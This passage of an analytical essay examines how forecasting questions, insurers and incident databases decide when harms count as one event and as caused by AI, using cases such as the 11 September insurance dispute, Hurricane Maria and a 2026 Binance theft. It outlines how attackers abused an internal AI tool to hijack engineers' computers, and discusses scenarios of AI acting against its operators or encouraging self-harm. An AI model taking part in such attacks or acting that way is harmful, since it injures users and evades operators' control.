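It also applies only when one rule is looser than the other, meaning that it groups together all the harms that the stricter rule groups together. With some pairs of rules, neither is looser. If two unrelated AI systems each kill 30 people on the same day, a rule that combines all AI deaths within three days gives one event of 60 deaths, while a rule that combines deaths from the same system gives two events of 30. But if one system kills 60 people over a year, the second rule gives the larger event.

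### One chatbot under four rules

Suppose a forecast question has a threshold of 50 deaths, and investigators link one chatbot to 10 deaths a month, evenly spaced, for a year. Whether the chatbot caused them is a separate question.

| Aggregation rule | Largest event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each death is a separate event | 1 death | No |
| Deaths within 3 days count together | 1 or 2 deaths | No |
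| Deaths within 365 days count together | 120 deaths | Yes, in month five |
| Deaths from the same system with a similar cause count together | 120 deaths | Yes, in month five |

The last two rules give different results if the deaths come more slowly. At four a month, a 365-day window never contains more than about 48 deaths, so the question doesn't resolve yes. The same-system rule has no time limit, so the count reaches 50 in month 13 and the question resolves yes.

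That rule resembles the AI Incident Database's test for a variant, although the variants' numbers stay separate and don't have to be added up. A threshold that depends on the total needs more precise definitions of "same system" and "similar cause" than the database gives. If the company replaces the underlying model every four months and each model counts as a new system, there are three events of 40 deaths and the answer is no, but if the product counts as one system whatever model it runs on, the answer is yes.

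The total can also split by cause. If six of the monthly deaths are suicides that the chatbot encouraged and four follow bad medical advice, the suicides reach 50 in month nine, while the medical deaths reach only 48 by month twelve.

A slow event also needs a date. If the deaths begin in October 2027, the fiftieth comes at the end of February 2028. An editor at the AI Incident Database would date the episode to October, when the harm began, but only 30 people would have died by the end of 2027. A question about events "in 2027" could resolve either way unless its criteria require the threshold to be reached within the year.

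### Windows of three days, a year and five years

A time window avoids arguments about what counts as the same system or a similar cause. It also sets a minimum rate of harm. A steady harm can reach a threshold of T deaths within w days only if it causes at least T / w deaths a day. With a threshold of 50 deaths and a window of 365 days, that is just over four deaths a month, so the slower version of the chatbot case doesn't qualify.

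The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini chose a very short window. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) contains about 30 questions, which he wrote because people often make confident claims about AI that are too vague to refute. Half are yes-or-no questions, and the rest ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer. The version on Manifold, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, leaves the number of deaths as an X. Carlini explains that he wants to know how bad the most severe AI catastrophe of the next few years will be, so he is asking for the largest total.

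The question begins with "an AI system", but one of Carlini's examples adds up all the at-fault deaths from self-driving cars, apparently including cars from different companies. Even with this broad count, a steady toll would reach 1,000 deaths in three days only if driverless cars killed about 122,000 people a year. In practice, only a sudden event could cause that many deaths in the window, such as a bad software update that reached a whole fleet at once.

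Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* uses a much longer window. It explicitly combines deadly incidents from different AI systems if they occur within 365 days, so two unrelated systems that each killed 500,000 people within that period would be enough. Deaths count only if the AI's operators couldn't reasonably have predicted its actions. Deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, as in war, don't count. Traders gave a 22% chance that the threshold would not be reached before 2100.

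The rule most naturally means that all the deaths must fall within a single period of 365 days, so a system that killed 400,000 people a year for ten years would never reach a million. But it could also mean that each incident counts as part of the same event as the one before it if less than a year separates them. The ten years of deaths would then count as one event with four million deaths. Adding words such as "within any single period of 365 days" would rule out the second reading.

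For the largest catastrophes, the Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths over a five-year period. In LEAP's question, an AI-related catastrophe has to kill more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. A 2022 forecasting tournament used nearly the same definition, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

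Five years is long enough to include a war, a pandemic or a famine that follows either, and nobody has to decide whether these are one event. But deaths must average roughly 450,000 a day over those five years for the question to resolve yes. If AI somehow led to the deaths of 1.9% of the world's population every year for a decade, nearly a fifth of humanity would die and the question would still resolve no.

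Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* covers a similar scale of harm but has a shorter limit, requiring the deaths to happen in less than three months. Traders gave it a 5% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a comment that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. If he is right, the length of the window matters little at this scale, because few outcomes would meet the longer limit but not the shorter one. It matters much more at 50 or 1,000 deaths, which an ordinary product could cause over several years.

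### "A clearly linked chain"

Rules about how harms must be connected leave more to interpretation than time windows, which leave little. Traders found this with Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, whose creator decided that deaths from driverless cars could be added together. The question starts from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of loss of life, which includes accidental and deliberate deaths, including suicides, from "the use or misuse of a technology system".

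To resolve yes, the question needs an official report or a credible article from a major news organisation, published by 31 December 2035. The source must state that at least 1,000 people died in "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents", and that a deployed AI system was a primary cause. It can't attribute the deaths solely to human error or the failure of non-AI equipment. The AI system must also have been directly involved in the operations that led to the deaths, for example by controlling a vehicle or telling someone it was safe to proceed.

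The criteria exclude "diffuse, long-term effects", such as a recommendation system allegedly worsening people's mental health in general, unless an investigation clearly ties a specific, countable death toll primarily to the system.

When a trader asked whether occasional deaths from a large fleet of self-driving cars would count once they passed 1,000, the creator answered "Yes", and added that self-driving cars probably wouldn't cause many deaths, since no Waymo had yet killed anyone. Manifold then added an AI-written summary of the reply, dated 3 December 2025, to the criteria. According to the summary, the deaths can accumulate "over time" as long as the AI system is blamed for them under the existing rules. Most readers would probably have expected ordinary car crashes to count separately, since a crash in Phoenix in March doesn't cause one in Atlanta in June.

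The answer fits the original wording only if the wording loses most of its apparent meaning. The exception for countable tolls suggests that the creator mainly wanted to exclude deaths that nobody could attribute. Crash deaths are easy to count, and the cars' shared software might link them. But if 1,000 crashes over ten years form a chain, so should 1,000 suicides that courts attribute one by one to the same chatbot. A trader who bought "yes" seems to have read the question cumulatively from the start. The trader linked to an article about AI weapons in Ukraine and commented that such weapons would probably kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years.

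Anyone who had bet "no" because ordinary crashes didn't look like a linked chain now had a worse bet, although nothing in the world had changed. The creator may not have seen the reply as a rule change, since it included reasons to think the case would never arise.

Manifold traders put the probability at 73%. Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 25% for the companion question on AI malfunction, which also requires 1,000 deaths unless the damage reaches $200 billion. Manifold's looser rule for adding up harms may explain part of the gap, but its question also runs four years longer and doesn't require a malfunction, and only six people had traded on it.

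### Two planes and $3.5 billion

Insurers have argued for decades about when separate losses count as one event, because their policies often set limits "per occurrence". The best-known dispute is over the attacks of 11 September 2001. *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, a 2003 federal appeal ruling published by OpenJurist, describes how it arose. In July 2001 the developer Larry Silverstein's company, which had just leased the World Trade Center, arranged about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence from around two dozen insurers. Two hijacked planes then hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. The loss far exceeded $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could recover up to that amount if the attacks counted as one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

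Only one of the insurers had issued a final policy by the day of the attacks. For each of the others, whether the attacks were one occurrence or two depended on the draft wording behind its agreement to provide cover. Silverstein's broker had sent several insurers a form that defined an occurrence as all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes", whatever the time or area over which they happened. For three insurers that had relied on this form, the court found that the attacks were clearly one occurrence, because two crashes under a single coordinated plan were at the very least a series of similar causes.

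Another insurer, Travelers, had insisted on its own form, which didn't define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that New York law defined an occurrence by its direct physical cause alone, so two impacts meant two occurrences. The court found no such settled meaning. It held that reasonable jurors could decide either way and should consider evidence of what the two sides had intended.

In December 2004 a jury found two occurrences under the policies it was considering, so the two plane strikes, sixteen minutes apart, counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. According to *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005), the jury's finding could give Silverstein up to $1.1 billion more than a finding of one occurrence.

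Two older cases discussed in the 2003 ruling show that the time between harms doesn't by itself determine whether they count as one event. In the first, two walls in adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart during very heavy rain. The insurer argued that the rain made this one accident, but the court found two. The walls belonged to separate buildings, and nothing suggested that the first flood would have caused the second if the second wall had been sound. In the second case, heavy snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart, and a jury also found two occurrences. The judge had told the jurors to ask whether the collapses were "a single, continuous event" or separate incidents with no causal connection.

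The dispute about the walls was about how far back to look for a cause. The same rain connected the two collapses, but the faults in the walls were separate. For liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, New York courts look no further back than the event that makes the policyholder liable, according to the ruling.

This reasoning is useful for AI, but it doesn't give an obvious answer. If a hundred driverless cars crash because of the same faulty update, each crash could be like a separate wall. But the builders may have made separate mistakes, while the car company made one mistake and copied it into every car. If the company is liable for releasing the update, all hundred crashes could count as one event. If the cars crash for a hundred different reasons, only the decision to put driverless cars on the road connects them, and that decision looks more like the rain.

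### Counting by the hour

Contracts with reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, often include an "hours clause". This lets an insurer treat all its losses from one storm within a set period, commonly 72 hours, as a single loss. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts, so it can include the worst of the damage.

The clause's seventy-two-hour window is the same length as Carlini's, but the clause also requires the losses to come from the same storm. The window can be short because storms pass. If a chatbot harms people at a steady rate, every three-day period is equally bad, so the insurer's freedom to move the window wouldn't capture more harm.

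In insurance, unlike in forecasting, a wide definition of an occurrence can favour either side, depending on the policy. If the policy has a limit per occurrence, as Silverstein's did, the policyholder wants the losses counted as many occurrences, but if it has a deductible, the first part of each loss that the policyholder has to bear, they want them counted as few. With a deductible of $1 million, the insurer pays nothing for ten separate losses of $1 million, but $9 million for one loss of $10 million. Both insurers and customers therefore have reasons to guard against definitions that are too wide or too narrow. The threshold in a forecasting question works only like the deductible, so merging losses always pushes towards the same answer.

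### The attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op

Cyberattacks resemble AI harms more than fires and storms do, because they can spread through software and hit many places at once. In Britain, an independent non-profit called the Cyber Monitoring Centre decides which attacks belong to the same event. It rates cyber events from one to five by their financial impact and the number of organisations affected. The scale starts at £100 million, and its top category is for events above £5 billion, according to *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* (Lewis, 2025). Lewis, who helped lead the project, hopes that insurers will eventually use these categories to define the limits of their cover.

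The Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the spring 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* lists three reasons: the same attacker was probably responsible, the attacks came to light close together, and the methods were similar. The Centre said attribution was ongoing, and it linked the attacks partly because one group had claimed both, according to TechRadar's *M&S and Co-op hacks publicly defined as a single attack*. It estimated the combined cost at £270 million to £440 million, which made this a Category 2 event.

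Harrods, a third retailer, suffered an attack at about the same time, and the same group claimed it. The Centre left it out because too little was known about its cause and impact. This looks odd given the timeline in Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*, in which news of the Marks & Spencer attack came on 22 April, Co-op followed on 30 April, and Harrods confirmed its attack on 1 May. A rule that grouped attacks made public within three days of each other would have joined Co-op to Harrods and left Marks & Spencer out.

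The Centre's choice was still reasonable, since it had to estimate a cost and had no information from which to estimate Harrods' share. But this made the scope of the event depend partly on what information was available. If Harrods had disclosed more, the Centre might have defined a larger event even if the hackers had done exactly the same things.

Grouping can also decide whether an event gets a rating at all. The Centre considers only events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*. Two attacks that cost £60 million each would meet the cost threshold only if they were counted as one event. The 2025 attacks probably didn't need to be grouped to meet it. Marks & Spencer had put its own cost at about £300 million, and Co-op later put the effect on its profits at £107 million,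 as Professional Security's *Cyber loss comments* reports.

By contrast, the Centre assessed the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as an event of its own. It affected more than 5,000 other organisations through the supply chain and cost about £1.9 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The losses clearly belonged to one event because they all followed from one company's assembly lines stopping. An AI failure at a cloud provider or a bank could likewise have thousands of victims and one obvious starting point.

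### Writing a rule for AI

The clearest lesson from insurance is to define the event before the loss. Silverstein and Travelers went before a jury because they had not agreed on a definition of "occurrence" in July 2001, and by September billions of dollars depended on it. The Manifold question on 1,000 deaths had the same weakness, but its creator could settle the matter with a one-word reply.

Resolvers can't easily fill a gap in a forecasting question the way courts can fill one in a contract, by using emails and testimony to work out what the two sides intended. Hundreds of people may have forecast on the question without negotiating its wording, and they may have understood it differently. The resolver can easily discover only the question writer's intention, which forecasters who joined early may never have known.

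AI also lacks some of the things that hold other events together. The two planes were part of one plan, and a single group claimed the attacks on the retailers. Nobody plans the deaths in the chatbot example, and no storm passes at the end of them. The best substitute is probably a shared fault, as in this rule:

> Deaths count as one event if official investigators attribute them to the same fault in the same product, including later versions that still have the fault, and they all occur within a single 365-day period.

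Deaths linked to the chatbot, at 10 a month, would count as one event if one fault explained them all, even if the company kept replacing the model. A question with a threshold of 50 deaths would then resolve yes once the total reached 50. Deaths from unrelated systems would count as separate events, and so would car crashes with different causes.

The word "fault" is the weak point in the criteria. Investigators can often trace a crash to a sensor or a line of code, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with desperate people may come from its training as a whole, so one investigator could count it as a single fault and another as several. Naming the behaviour in advance, such as encouraging self-harm, could reduce this problem, but the criteria would then exclude dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought of.

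Forecasters who also care about slower harm could add a second question without the 365-day limit. Giving it a lower probability than the first question would be a mistake. If its probability is higher, the difference is the estimated chance that one fault will kill 50 people, but too slowly to count under the first question.

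## When a harm counts as caused by AI

Adding up the deaths from one fault is useful only after someone has established that the fault was in an AI system and that it caused the deaths. Forecasters and record-keepers use at least five tests for this, which are roughly as follows, from loosest to strictest.

1. AI was implicated. For Atherton and McGregor, this means that an AI system played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was neither the only cause nor the main one.
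2. The harm wouldn't have happened but for the AI system. Manifold's question about $1 billion of losses requires this.
3. AI was a primary cause. Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths before 2036 needs a credible source that says so.
4. AI malfunctioned. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly.
5. AI acted against its operators' wishes. A series of Manifold questions about disasters before 2029 excludes anything that an AI system did on an authorised person's orders.

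Suppose a power company uses an AI system to choose which districts to cut off during a shortage. It cuts off a district with a hospital, the hospital's backup generator fails to start, and 60 patients die. A question with a threshold of 50 deaths could resolve either way, depending on which test it uses. The AI system was clearly implicated. The deaths pass the but-for test if a human controller would have chosen another district, but not if the controller would have made the same choice from the same data. An official inquiry might well name the generator as the primary cause. If the company had left the hospital off its list of protected sites, the system didn't malfunction, because it followed the list. It acted against its operators' wishes only if the hospital was on the list and it cut the power anyway.

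The order is only rough, because "primary" describes how much AI contributed and "malfunction" describes how it behaved. If an AI fire alarm misses a fire that an arsonist started, it has malfunctioned, but most investigators would call the arsonist the primary cause. A cloned voice can be the main reason a fraud victim paid, even though the cloning software worked as designed. So a forecaster can't assume that a question about malfunctions has a lower probability than one about primary causes.

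Some records use a looser standard than any of these. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) is a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor and doesn't represent its official views. It describes AI as having "amplified" the scale and sophistication of cryptocurrency thefts totalling more than $600 million. Thefts that would have succeeded without AI could meet that standard. The entry also makes the much stronger claim that AI directly caused the losses.

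### A world without the AI system

The but-for test requires an editor to judge what would have happened without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor's version makes this a little easier, because the editor only has to decide whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way. But the editor still has to imagine what would have replaced the system. The Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who came out from between two stopped vehicles. If the alternative is an empty road, the crash passes the test, because nothing would have hit her at that moment. If the alternative is a human driver in a similar car, the crash may fail the test, because she came out from between the vehicles and might still have been hurt. For a taxi service, the human driver seems the fairer comparison, because most passengers would have made the journey some other way.

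The but-for test can also attribute the same death to several causes, because each may have been necessary. In the hospital example, preventing any one of the power shortage, the AI system's choice or the generator's failure would have saved the patients, so the test attributes all 60 deaths to each of the three. Adding up separate tallies of deaths from power shortages, AI and faulty generators would therefore give 180 deaths instead of 60.

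The test can also rule out every cause of a harm. Suppose two AI systems send false shutdown commands to a power station in the same second, and either command alone would have shut it down. Removing either system would not have prevented the blackout, so neither counts as a cause under the test, although together they clearly caused it.

AI can also make a harm larger without being necessary for it. The research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance has estimated that AI-enabled scams are 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). If that ratio held for a $1.2 billion fraud, the fraud would have cost victims about $270 million without AI, and AI would have added about $930 million. A question with a $1 billion threshold would resolve yes if the whole loss counted and no if only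 the amount added by AI counted, but few questions specify which amount to use.

An incident archive can record doubt about what caused a harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes a classification scheme that separates known technical causes from likely or merely possible ones, which helps when the only evidence is an incomplete news report. Analysts had applied it to 188 incidents by 2024. A yes-or-no forecasting question has no option for "likely", so its resolver has to give a definite answer despite the doubt or decline to give one.

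### Whether the system was AI at all

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. MCAS came up when the Metaculus question was still a draft.

MCAS applied fixed rules to those readings. The forum user who raised it didn't think it was AI, and the question's author could find no description of it that mentioned machine learning. Manifold's exclusion of traditional software bugs would rule MCAS out. The AI Incident Database's definition is less clear-cut. Atherton and McGregor associate AI with abilities such as perception, prediction and reasoning, and they accept that an AI system can include sensors, rules and mechanical parts. MCAS had sensors and rules, but it's hard to argue that anything resembling human intelligence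 played a meaningful role in it.

The forum user was more interested in a future system like MCAS, in which a small AI component performs reasonably well but engineers give it too much control over the aircraft. The user wanted the question to distinguish this case from one in which the AI itself proves untrustworthy. The published question partly does so by requiring a malfunction. The AI Incident Database doesn't need the distinction, because its definition of an AI system includes the operators and working practices around a model. A sound model that people use badly can therefore still be implicated.

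Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to classify an event as an AI incident just because an organisation calls its program "AI" or an AI company is involved.

### When people give the orders or check the work

Misuse, military action and human review cause recurring disputes because a person makes a decision between the AI system and the harm. The AI Incident Database includes misuse, so a deepfake scam counts even if the software worked as designed. Forecasters usually want a narrower definition, and the creator of Manifold's $1 billion question has ruled on several examples. The table compares those rulings with the probable results under the Metaculus criteria.

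| Case | Manifold creator's ruling | Metaculus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI system to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it | Counts | Excluded, because a person ordered it |
| Terrorists use ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb | Doesn't count | Excluded, because there was no malfunction |
| ChatGPT invents a new type of bomb for them, with a much bigger explosion | Counts | Excluded, because there was no malfunction |
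| AI-led military hardware makes a strike that its operators didn't intend | Counts, if manual control would have avoided it | Counts, if nobody was negligent |
| People skip checks on the AI that a contract requires | Counts | Excluded as negligence |
| A person reviews, edits and submits faulty code that AI wrote | Probably doesn't count | Unclear |

Under most of the Manifold rulings, AI has to either control the plan or give people an ability they didn't already have. For example, ChatGPT adds little for terrorists building an ordinary bomb, because they could use a manual. Deepfakes don't count if people merely use AI as a tool, like Photoshop, but a campaign that people start and AI largely runs does count. The question's creator originally planned to resolve cases in between as N/A. A trader objected that this would cancel any profits already made and suggested a percentage instead.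 The creator promised to try for a definite yes or no and was willing to consider 50%, but thought finer percentages would be too subjective.

The military ruling works best when a weapon fires at something nobody chose. It's less helpful if an AI system wrongly identifies a house as a command post and an officer approves the strike after a few seconds. The officer meant to hit that house, so in one sense the strike was intended. But the officer would not have chosen it without the AI system's mistake, so the strike passes the but-for test. A resolver would have to decide whether "unintended" refers to the target's location or to what the officer believed was there.

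Code review raises the same problem in civilian life. The Manifold creator is reluctant to blame AI for reviewed code, comparing it to smart autocomplete, which many programmers use and nobody blames for their bugs. This is fair if the programmer understands the code and could realistically have caught the mistake. It's much less convincing if an employee has to approve 500 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day, or about one a minute. The European Commission's draft guidance, by contrast, gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system's misreading of a scan, and still counts the system's error as a cause.

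Together, the Manifold rulings oddly count a disaster if a company skipped a required check, but may not count the same disaster if an employee glanced at the AI system's work and approved it, even though the glance made no difference. The Metaculus criteria avoid this by excluding negligence, but that also excludes many of the accidents people worry about most, because failing to monitor an AI system properly is one of the most likely ways for its mistakes to cause damage. A better rule for both would depend on whether the reviewer had enough time and information to catch the error.

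### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. Early explanations hardly involved AI. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, suggested that an engineer's compromised laptop might be involved. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence that AI had been used.

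On 3 November, Binance published initial findings that hackers had used one of its own AI tools in the attack. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes the steps of the attack.

- In June, an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but information about his role and his colleagues had already leaked.
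- In September, the attackers posed as executives of another company and interviewed a second employee for a job. They tricked him into downloading a coding assignment that infected his work computer.
- On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. On one, they found permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.
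- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that launched the theft.

The size of the loss is the easy part to judge. It is well above $1 billion, even after subtracting the roughly $2.85 billion that Binance froze or intercepted, which leaves about $3.5 billion.

AI was implicated on 20 October, according to Binance. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's list of the attackers' techniques, which includes "compromised internal AI tooling". In the June download, by contrast, the engineer was looking for an AI coding tool, but nothing suggests that the tool itself did any harm. The AI Incident Database excludes cases in which AI is merely adjacent to the story.

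The but-for test is much harder to apply. In its initial report, Binance didn't disclose which function of the internal tool the attackers abused, as Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out. If the tool could run commands on other people's computers, it may have been the attackers' only practical route. If it only helped them find information, they could probably have succeeded without it. They had already compromised two employees' computers by other means, so another fake interview might have worked. But Binance reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, so another attempt could easily have failed.

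In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "None of it required a model." Cybore makes a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But his list matches Binance's account, and it suggests that AI was one cause among several rather than the primary one. It doesn't settle the but-for test, because an attack with five ordinary steps and one AI step can still fail without the AI step.

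Even if the AI tool was necessary for the theft, some of the loss may also have depended on Binance's own systems, which slowed its response. According to Mynavi News, the attackers gave themselves authority over some of the company's wallets on the Ethereum blockchain, and Binance couldn't cancel that authority by halting withdrawals. It couldn't revoke it with a single key either, because the company splits control of its keys among several parties. Binance revoked the authority about four hours after the theft began.

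It is not known whether the tool malfunctioned. If it did what any logged-in engineer could have told it to do, it worked as designed and the weakness was in who could use it. The test of operators' wishes is also ambiguous here. Binance didn't want its tool to help thieves, but the thieves were giving the instructions, so the tool may have done what the people operating it at the time wanted.

None of the steps Binance has described in the theft involved the attackers using AI to scan code for flaws. AI tools may be far more thorough at this than people, as Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao warned days after the theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*. The laundering came after the loss, and it provides little evidence of AI use anyway. The hackers moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but Greig quotes the co-founder of a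 blockchain security firm who thought this was probably ordinary automation with human oversight, not the work of an AI agent.

It isn't clear whether any forecasting question has resolved on the theft. Under Manifold's $1 billion question, a cyberattack counts only if AI led it and it would have been impossible without AI. People planned this theft over several months, so it probably shouldn't resolve the question to yes on its own, although the creator could treat it as borderline. For the Metaculus question, someone would need to show that the tool behaved unexpectedly. Even then, a resolver would have to explain why the attackers' orders and Binance's loose permissions didn't rule the case out.

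### Harm caused and harm prevented

An AI system can cause harm and still cause less than the people it replaces. Gross harm is the harm the system causes. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm that would have happened without the system, so measuring it amounts to applying the but-for test to a whole fleet of vehicles instead of a single crash.

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 18 crashes for every 100 with human drivers. The gross figure, which counts only crashes the AI caused, is at most 18, because other drivers may have caused some of them. The net figure, which subtracts the crashes human drivers would have had, is minus 82.

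Waymo benefits from this result, which also depends on the drivers it chose for comparison. Comparing its cars with people who drive on the same streets at the same times would be more informative than using a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Because the figure is for injury crashes, it can't show by itself how many deaths the cars prevented.

Net harm is the better measure for a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars, but it's a poor measure of what happened to the victims, because the people hurt in the 18 crashes may not be the ones human drivers would have hurt. If a driverless car hits a child a human driver would have avoided, AI has harmed that child, however many other people it has protected. This is a good reason for incident databases to count gross harm. Forecasters can use either measure but need to say which.

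Subtracting the harm AI prevents from the harm it causes can also go too far. Binance said in May 2026 that its AI security systems had prevented $10.53 billion in losses from scams and phishing, according to The Block. If a resolver blamed the whole October theft on AI and then subtracted that figure, Binance's use of AI would still have prevented over $4 billion more in losses than it caused. That would be an absurd way to decide whether an AI incident occurred. The security systems and the hijacked tool did different jobs, and nobody observed what users would have lost without the protection. If a question uses net harm at all, it should compare an AI system only with whatever would have done the same job.

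### Why gradual harm strains every test

Both the loosest and the strictest tests work poorly for slow harms. Once most large employers use some AI, it is implicated in almost any change in employment, so the loosest test rules out very little. The strictest tests leave out almost all slow harms, because software that takes over graduates' work usually functions properly and does what the employer wants.

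"Primary cause" isn't much easier to apply, because the main cause can change over time. Interest rates might cause most of a fall in hiring one year, and AI might cause most of it two years later. A resolver who has to name one primary cause for the whole period could reasonably choose either.

The but-for test has a different weakness, which comes from the word "probably". Suppose a bank's old lending process would have rejected 10,000 of this year's applicants. Its new AI model rejects the same 10,000 and another 2,000 who should have had loans, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. The chance that AI caused any particular rejection is

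(12,000 − 10,000) / 12,000 ≈ 17%

so each applicant would probably have been rejected anyway. All 12,000 cases fail the test when an editor considers them one at a time, even though the model certainly caused 2,000 of them. An individual rejection would pass only if the model had more than doubled the total, to over 20,000. A forecasting question that counts individually established cases would put the harm at zero, while one that compares totals would put it at 2,000.

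## How deaths, money and intangible harm are counted

Death tolls also depend on whether the count includes only deaths that someone can establish individually or also those that appear only in totals. If an AI system's mistake caused a week-long blackout, and everyone agreed on the event and its cause, a question with a threshold of 50 deaths could still resolve either way, depending on which deaths the resolver counted.

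### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

Doctors and coroners faced this problem long before AI. *A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017), from the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), distinguishes direct from indirect disaster deaths. A death is direct if it results from the forces of the disaster or their immediate consequences, such as a collapsing building. It is indirect if unsafe or unhealthy conditions before, during or after the disaster contributed to it. In the CDC's example of an indirect death, a 59-year-old woman with emphysema dies three days after a hurricane. The storm has cut off the power, and carbon monoxide from a generator in her house has reached three times the danger level.

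The CDC recommends a but-for test, including in its *Death Certification Fact Sheets* (2026). Under this test, a death counts if the person would not have died when they did without the event. A patient with a month to live who dies because of a blackout therefore counts as one death, the same as a healthy child.

The doctor or coroner also has to write the disaster's name on the death certificate, or the official count may miss the death. Statisticians can get round this by estimating excess deaths:

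excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the disaster

An estimate of excess deaths can include people whose death certificates mention only a heart attack, but it can't show which of the dead would otherwise have lived. After the AI blackout, investigators might find 10 direct deaths and 30 indirect ones, while statisticians estimate 90 excess deaths, the only figure above the threshold of 50.

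### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. The first official count of 64 deaths was far too low, partly because the island hadn't adopted the CDC's procedure for certifying disaster deaths, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. Some doctors also told researchers they were reluctant to list the storm on death certificates because the judgement seemed subjective and they worried about liability.

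Those interviews come from George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a study that the island's governor commissioned. The researchers used monthly records from July 2010 to August 2017 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, allowing for age, sex, season and local poverty. They also allowed for people leaving, since Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8% between September 2017 and February 2018. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so ignoring the departures would have hidden some of the excess. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths over those six months, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,658 to 3,290.

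Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reports that the governor adopted 2,975 as the official toll on 28 August 2018. A question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths would have looked like a clear no for eleven months, then become a clear yes. If the question had counted only deaths in 2017, the new figure wouldn't have settled it, because it included deaths in January and February 2018.

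A threshold of 3,000 would have been worse, because the official figure is 25 deaths short of it and the confidence interval extends well above it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a 44% chance that the true number was over 3,000. CGTN's *Puerto Rico's death toll from Hurricane Maria raised to nearly 3,000* mentions two other estimates, 1,085 from a Pennsylvania State University study and 4,645 from a team led by Harvard. The governor acknowledged that 2,975 was an estimate when he made it official, so a resolver using the official toll would have been relying on his choice of study.

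The period over which deaths are counted can matter even more than the method. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* covers storms from 1930 to 2015 and finds that deaths stay above the expected level for 15 years after a storm. It estimates 7,000 to 11,000 excess deaths for the average storm, compared with 24 immediate deaths in government statistics. On these figures, most of the harm from a single event such as a storm is gradual.

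Excess deaths are a poor measure of smaller disasters. The estimate for Hurricane Maria had a margin of error of about 316 deaths, about six times the 50-death threshold in LEAP's question. If an AI failure killed 60 people across Puerto Rico over six months, a resolver couldn't distinguish those deaths from normal variation and would have to examine individual cases instead.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

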